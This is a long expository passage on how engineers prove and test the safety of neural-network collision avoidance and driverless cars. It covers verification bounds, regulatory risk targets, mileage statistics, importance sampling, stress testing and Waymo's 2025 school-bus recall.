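Suppose the network might issue either of two advisories in a cell, and each advisory has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under the first advisory, the worst cells these outcomes could reach have limits of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, so the probability-weighted sum is 0.01 + 0.003 + 0.02 = 0.033. Under the second, the limits are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.05, and the sum is 0.036. The cell's limit is the higher figure, 0.036, even if the network issues the second advisory in only one corner of the cell.

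Together, these worst-case choices can make the limit too high to be useful. In a trial with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first calculation gave a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing. Splitting the cells that contributed most to the error lowered the limit to 0.0268. The calculation for the full VerticalCAS model took ten days. It gave a limit of 0.0473 when both aircraft began in level flight and 0.0605 for the worst starting position, both 40 seconds before the aircraft lost horizontal separation.

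A limit of 0.0473 allows almost one NMAC in 21 such encounters. The true probability under the same assumptions is lower, and the simulations also gave lower figures, but an actual rate as high as the limit would be poor. The calculation assumes an unreliable pilot who responds a second late and accelerates the wrong way 20 percent of the time after an advisory. It also applies to the worst height difference between the aircraft.

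In another respect, the model may understate the risk. It treats the pilot's mistakes as independent from one second to the next, so the chance of a mistake in five consecutive seconds is only 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Real departures from the advice tend to persist, as at Überlingen, so an upper limit calculated for independent mistakes doesn't apply to them.

### Networks that read camera images

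All these proofs concern networks whose inputs are a few physical quantities. An engineer can write "intruder directly ahead" as a range of angles and distances, and compare the network's answer with the correct one from the cost table. But nobody has a formula for the set of pixel values that show a cyclist in a car's camera, so the engineer can't state the property "brake for every cyclist" in a form that a verifier can check.

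One substitute is local robustness, meaning the network gives the same answer for every image close enough to a chosen one. Kaulen and colleagues describe several competition problems of this type. One uses vision transformers, a common design for image networks, and allows each pixel's brightness to change by up to 1/255 of its range. Its organisers had to shrink the networks to make verification feasible, and the smaller networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. If a network mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, a proof of robustness for that image guarantees that the network will make the same mistake on very similar images.

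Another substitute is to generate the images from quantities that engineers can specify. In one competition problem, a network generates a small picture of a vehicle from five numbers, the vehicle's distance and four others that vary the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the specified distance. A similar problem covers an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The property being checked has a clear physical meaning, but the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, which may not include rain on the lens or a vehicle on its side.

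Researchers are adapting the tools to image networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, and α,β-CROWN already handles both convolutional networks and transformers. CORA, which came fourth in 2025, can also check a network in a closed loop, for example whether it keeps a car at a safe distance for a set time. But the methods that cover every possible flight depend on dividing the inputs into cells. VerticalCAS needed 653,600 cells for three quantities. The traffic-sign problems in the competition have up to 12,000 inputs, and dividing each in two would make 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ cells. Katz, Julian and colleagues say that their method will not scale well to images.

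### A proved property and a low level of harm

Every proof that covers a period of time also needs a model of what other people will do. In the VerticalCAS proof, the intruding aircraft stays level, and in Bak and Tran's, it flies straight. On a city street, the designer faces the same choice as with a safety filter. If the model allows everything people could do, no moving car can be proved safe. If it allows less, the proof doesn't apply when someone does something outside the model.

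The property may also be a poor measure of harm. VerticalCAS passes with a vertical gap of 101 feet and would fail with 99, though the danger is almost the same. The proof also doesn't account for the downside of alerts. Retraining HorizontalCAS with a lower penalty for alerts made its proof stronger, but a system that orders a turn whenever another aircraft is in range might be even easier to verify, and pilots would soon ignore it. All these proofs also assume that the network's inputs are correct. Amazon's drones in Oregon stopped their propellers because the software had the wrong altitude, and a correct proof that the software always stops them after landing would not have prevented this.

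A failed proof is just as hard to translate into an estimate of harm. Bak and Tran showed that the prototype networks can steer a drone into a collision that would not otherwise have happened. Yet in simulated traffic, an earlier network trained on the same kind of table had about 18 percent fewer near midair collisions (NMACs) than the table. Engineers can use the counterexamples to correct the network but can't tell from them how often a drone in service would fail this way.

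## Showing by testing that harm is rare enough

Engineers estimate how often a system will do harm by counting harmful events on real roads or in simulation. The count is only useful if somebody has decided how much harm is acceptable.

### The levels of harm that regulators accept

Aviation authorities have used numerical targets for decades. The rules for driverless cars mostly describe the required level of safety in words.

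| Rule | Requirement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles (2022) | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as a suggestion |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | None |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (2026) | No unreasonable risk | None in the drafts |
| Large aeroplanes | Each catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
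| European drone flights that need a risk assessment | Very few deaths on the ground | 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour |

The EU number comes from a footnote to Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Under the regulation's original text, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. According to the footnote, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour "could be considered" when a system first enters the market, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the result. At an average of 30 mph, this rate is one death per 300 million miles, a little over a quarter of the US rate for human drivers.

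The target is a rate, so it allows more deaths as the fleet grows. If 100,000 vehicles each drove 3,000 hours a year, the target would allow 30 deaths a year. The EU originally limited how many vehicles of each type a manufacturer could sell. An amendment removed that limit for automated valet parking in March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

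The EU rules are more exact about individual manoeuvres. For example, a driverless car turning across traffic that has right of way must leave enough time that nobody has to brake harder than 3 m/s² after a 1.5-second reaction time. The rules also forbid software from weighing lives by personal characteristics, or from valuing occupants' lives above those of people outside the car. An inspector can check such requirements in a few tests, but passing them doesn't show how often the car will cause harm.

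The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185 in June 2026. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafts relied on audits of the manufacturer, tests, reports on vehicles in service and a safety case, a written argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

The aviation figure comes from a rough calculation. Large aeroplanes once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and around a tenth of these resulted from system failures. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion hours. The limit covers equipment failures, so it doesn't obviously apply to software that works as designed but makes a bad choice, as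 Cruise's did in San Francisco.

The European drone target combines the probability that a drone crashes with the probability that a crash kills somebody. A drone that crashes once in 10,000 flight hours meets the target if no more than one crash in 100 kills somebody. An operator can therefore meet the target with a fairly unreliable drone by flying over empty fields.

Regulators judge a collision avoidance system by its risk ratio, the measure used to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. Katz and colleagues report about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours for passenger jets, nearly a hundredfold improvement since 1970. For light aircraft and other general aviation in the United States, the rate is about one per 4 million flight hours.

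### Why beating the average driver is not enough

Carmakers usually propose a simpler target of fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Koopman and Widen accept this as a minimum but argue that it is hard to measure and leaves out too much.

It is difficult to choose which human drivers to compare the vehicle with. The US average includes drunk drivers, twelve-year-old cars, snow and dangerous rural roads, so a new robotaxi on dry city streets should beat it easily. In Pennsylvania alone, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. About 30 percent of US road deaths involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit, so leaving out those deaths would lower the target from 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles to roughly 0.84. Britain's "careful and competent" standard suggests a stricter comparison of this kind, but researchers can't tell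 from crash records which drivers were careful.

The car's other equipment can also make a poor computer driver look safe. Suppose human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in ordinary cars and 0.8 in cars with automatic emergency braking. A driverless car with the same braking system causes 1.08. Its maker can truthfully advertise 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers cause in ordinary cars, although a person driving the same car would cause about a quarter fewer deaths than the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

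People may also demand a much larger improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey in which respondents would tolerate a self-driving car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but the risk they found broadly acceptable was about a hundred times lower. In a 2017 report, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, favoured allowing the cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers, because waiting longer would lead to more deaths. That argument is strong if the cars really are 10 percent safer and keep improving, but weaker if the estimate is uncertain, because the people exposed to the cars now would bear the risk of a mistake.

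Finally, the total doesn't show who gets hurt or how. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but the remaining ones all happen because the cars roll through stop signs. A regulator would be unlikely to accept either pattern if the manufacturer could fix it. This is a good reason to set separate requirements for harm to particular groups and for traffic violations.

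### How many miles without a death

Even the simplest target takes a huge amount of driving to test. Let r be the true number of deaths per mile and n the number of miles driven. If deaths are independent, the chance of having none is approximately

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

The highest death rate r still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on r is about 3/n.

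US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. The required distance grows as human drivers get safer. RAND's Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, who made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used a lower rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at 25 mph, day and night.

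Waymo's fleet averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate it covers 250 million miles in 64 weeks, which looked impossible in 2016. Tesla would need more than eight years to cover the same distance at the pace of its best week.

The mileage rises quickly if anyone dies:

| Deaths | 95 percent upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.2 per 100 million |
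|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 646 million |

Waymo's record includes deaths if it counts every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, killing a person in another vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo car and died after another vehicle hit him. Leaving out these deaths because the robotaxi was not at fault would make the comparison with the national rate unfair, since that rate includes deaths whoever caused them. Counting every death against each vehicle involved would also be unfair, because it would count a death in a two-car crash twice, while the national rate counts it once. The sound comparison uses the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per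 mile driven, for Waymo and for the country as a whole.

A safe fleet can easily fail the test by bad luck. If a fleet's true death rate is half the human rate, it will average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and the chance that it has none is only 22 percent. Proving a small improvement takes far more driving. To have an even chance of showing that it is 10 percent safer than human drivers, a fleet must drive about 22.5 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 270 deaths. At Waymo's 2026 pace, that would take more than a century.

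Showing by testing that a vehicle meets the target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour requires 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour requires 3 billion hours. All the world's passenger jets together fly about 75 million hours a year, so they would need 40 years to complete the test. Aviation regulators therefore never expected to verify the target by flying. Manufacturers instead calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure from the measurable failure rates of individual parts, assuming that backup systems fail independently.

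### The crash records of Waymo and Tesla

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence much sooner. US drivers injure roughly 75 people per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that autonomous vehicles match them.

In the most detailed comparison, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted crashes regardless of fault and compared the rates with those of police-reported crashes by human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. They raised the human rates to account for crashes not reported to the police.

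| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% |

A 92 percent reduction means about one-twelfth as many crashes. Waymo's chief safety officer gave the same ratio for pedestrian injuries, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

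These differences are too large to be due to chance, and the most obvious biases are probably too small to explain them. Even if careful drivers in new cars had half as many pedestrian crashes as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 84 percent lower than theirs. But Waymo's employees did the study, and an outsider can't fully check how they matched the human figures to the streets where the cars drove. The miles also exclude freeways, where crashes are more often fatal. And 56.7 million miles is too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would cause fewer than one death on average over that distance.

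Koopman and Widen warn that predicting deaths from injuries can also fail if many cars crash at once from a shared cause, such as a bad update or a city-wide power cut.

Much less is known about Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla had the crash descriptions in its 2025 reports to NHTSA withheld as confidential. The early robotaxis also carried an employee who could stop the car, so their record doesn't measure the software alone. A crash count is hard to interpret without a description of each crash or a comparison with human drivers on the same streets.

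### Building a simulator from radar tracks

Developers can simulate far more encounters than they could stage in real life. Katz and colleagues describe how aviation researchers build an encounter model, which generates realistic pairs of flights that pass close to each other.

The researchers first search radar recordings for aircraft that came near one another. They then fit two networks of probabilities to these encounters. The first generates a starting situation and preserves links between quantities, such as the tendency of high-flying aircraft to fly faster. The second generates each aircraft's movements from one moment to the next. The model generates both flights together when the aircraft are under air traffic control, because a controller's instructions affect both, and separately when they are flying by sight without a controller.

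Simulation results are only as reliable as the model of how the aircraft fly. When a new type of aircraft has no flight history, researchers have to rely on expert judgement about how it will fly.

The ACAS Xa team used flight tests to check whether the simulator was accurate and to find problems with alerts. They flew 279 scripted encounters, all designed to keep the aircraft safely apart. Even 279 random encounters without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 percent. Nine months of ordinary flying then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed further changes.

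### Importance sampling

Simulation alone doesn't solve the problem that failures are rare. To estimate the probability p of a failure to within about 10 percent, a simulator has to produce around 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs. If p is 10⁻⁹, that is 100 billion runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of an encounter x, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, the estimate from N runs is

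estimated probability = (1/N) · Σ p(x)/q(x)

where the sum includes only the runs that end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

If an intruder turns suddenly in one of every 10,000 encounters, and one in 100 of those turns leads to an NMAC, the true probability of an NMAC is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the simulated intruder instead turns in half of 10,000 runs, about 50 runs will end in an NMAC. Each of those gets a weight equal to the turn's real probability divided by its simulated probability, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce as many NMACs.

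The method works well only if the designer knows where the danger is. Suppose a sensor fault also causes an NMAC in one of every million encounters in which the intruder flies straight. The true total is then two in a million. Only 5,000 of the simulated intruders fly straight, so the fault has a 99.5 percent chance of never appearing, which would leave the estimate at half the true value. If it appears, that single run has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to around 200 in a million. The usual error estimate would not reveal a missed fault, because the 50 failures would look like plenty of evidence.

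Researchers can use the cross-entropy method to search for a better way of choosing encounters. It runs some simulations, picks out those that came closest to a near mid-air collision, makes similar encounters more likely, and repeats the process. This reduces the guesswork, but the method can still concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to make a system fail. The learning agent controls the system's surroundings, such as the other aircraft's movements, sensor errors and the pilot's delays. It earns a reward for causing a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and loses points for each unlikely event it uses. Katz and colleagues report that ACAS X was one of the first systems tested this way.

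The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the event's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent finds the most probable path to failure by minimizing the total penalty. For example, one path to an NMAC might consist of three small errors, each with a probability of 0.1, for a total penalty of 6.9. Another might consist of a single error with a probability of 0.0001, for a penalty of 9.2. The agent chooses the first path, which is ten times as likely. Without the penalty, it might steer the intruder into the aircraft in a way no pilot would fly, and engineers would learn little from that.

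Engineers can't get a failure rate from these failures, just as they can't from the counterexamples from a failed proof. One very likely failure may matter less than 10,000 different ones that are each slightly less likely. If the search finds nothing, the system may be safe, or the search may have been too short. A formal proof doesn't have that weakness, but it relies on restrictive assumptions, as the verification of the ACAS Xu networks showed.

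### Dense reinforcement learning for cars

Cars are harder to test this way because a trip involves many road users and thousands of moments at which one of them could do something unusual. If an importance sampling method changes the probabilities at every moment, the weights that correct for those changes multiply and become extremely uneven. A learning agent also struggles because it learns nothing about crashes from uneventful moments, and almost every moment is uneventful.

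In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues remove the uneventful moments from an agent's training data and join the remaining ones together, so the agent learns only from moments when a crash is possible. The agent controls the vehicles around the one being tested. These drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, when it is most likely to reveal a weakness in the tested vehicle. The researchers record how much more likely they made each move and weight the crashes accordingly, as in the aircraft example.

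Researchers tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic around it. Their method let them estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If it sped up estimates of death rates by the same factor, 250 million miles of testing would shrink to between 2,500 and 250,000 miles.

That gain depends on how well the simulated drivers match real ones. If real drivers cut in twice as often as those in the model, the estimate will be wrong, however many crashes the simulation produces. Feng and colleagues also sent the positions of the simulated vehicles to the car electronically, so its cameras and lidar never had to detect them. The test would miss a fault like the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman with the bicycle.

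### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for these buses and then drive past them. Waymo explains this behavior in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had a feature that made them avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. It had not caused this problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of the way. The company had given the cars two aims that could conflict, waiting for the bus and not blocking it, and the new predictions, whether or not they were more accurate, changed which aim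 the cars followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo's safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
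| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles |

With the fix, the cars no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

The violations continued, and the Austin school district reported another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district eventually documented 19, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

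The January case had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Correcting the priority between two aims could not have prevented this, because the car received a false answer about the scene.

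In its new query, NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

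Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The repair was finished about nine weeks after the wide release of the faulty software in mid-September, and the query came almost a year after the repair. If there had been 10 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second, 60 percent would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three-quarters. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

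Citations are also a poor count of violations, because someone has to record the car and report it, and schools close for much of the summer. A much better measure would be how often a car that encounters a stopped school bus drives past it. By the same rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 such encounters without a violation to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. With a fleet of thousands, the company could quickly collect that evidence and publish it.

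### What earlier miles prove after an update

The feature that later caused the violations was present during millions of miles of driving before August 2025, but those miles didn't reveal the problem because the new prediction method had not yet triggered the feature. The injury statistics wouldn't have revealed it either, since none of the cars hit anyone. By contrast, those statistics do include a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, for which NHTSA lists one injury.

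A strict statistician might restart the mileage count with each software release. The August and November releases were eleven weeks apart, and at its 2026 pace the fleet drives about 43 million miles in that time. Even with no deaths, that mileage would show only that the death rate was below 7 per 100 million miles, nearly six times the US average. No manufacturer that regularly updates its software could pass such a test.

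Restarting the mile count after every software update is too strict, because most of the software and all of the hardware usually stay the same, but counting all the old miles in full is too generous, because the update may have introduced a fault. Suppose a fleet's long record supports a rate of 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and an update has a 99 percent chance of leaving that rate unchanged and a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that raises it to 20. The expected rate after the update is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.4, which is twice the earlier estimate. The old miles provide no direct evidence about the 1 percent chance of a fault. To estimate it, the manufacturer needs to know how often its past updates introduced faults and how many of those faults its tests caught before release.

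New places and roads raise the same difficulty. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). In November it recalled 4,488 vehicles after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company had no final fix and kept its cars off freeways. Miles on city streets couldn't have shown how the cars would respond to a closed freeway lane. Keeping them off freeways again limits their driving to conditions the evidence covers.

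### What a safety case adds

In a safety case, the manufacturer states what has to be true for the vehicle to be safe in a particular setting, and gives evidence for each claim. The argument for school buses might run like this:

1. The car recognises a stopped bus with active signals in at least a stated share of encounters.
2. Once it has stopped, no other aim can make it move before the signals end.
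3. A remote assistant can't release the car with a single mistaken answer.
4. If cars pass more than a stated number of buses, the company restricts the service.

Mileage supports the first claim only if the company counts encounters with buses. The second depends on how the software prioritizes goals, so engineers could check it in simulation by testing every prediction that might make the car move. The third is about people and procedures, which no test of the driving software covers.

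The argument is most useful when something changes. If the second claim had explicitly depended on the car's predictions, the new prediction method would have given the company a reason to test the car around school buses again before the August release. The company could have kept the evidence that still applied, such as its brake tests, and replaced the rest.

A safety case can still omit a claim that turns out to matter. Waymo's engineers may not have imagined that a rule for avoiding obstruction could conflict with a school bus's stop arm, and if so, writing the argument down would not have helped. The writers may also be biased because they want the vehicle to pass. Fourteen people died when a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors because its writers had assumed from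 the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer who is paid to find gaps is therefore as important as the document.

Under EU rules, the approval authority spot-checks the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. It must report serious crashes without delay and show every year that the system's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before approval. The authority can use these reports to discover that the argument was wrong, but only after the cars have been in service.

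The fourth claim on the list could limit the harm in the meantime. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of Waymo's repair. The Austin district asked the company to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off, and Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would comply. A threshold agreed before release would have made such a pause automatic. Waymo would have lost a few hours of service a day, and the pause would have protected children before anyone had identified the fault.
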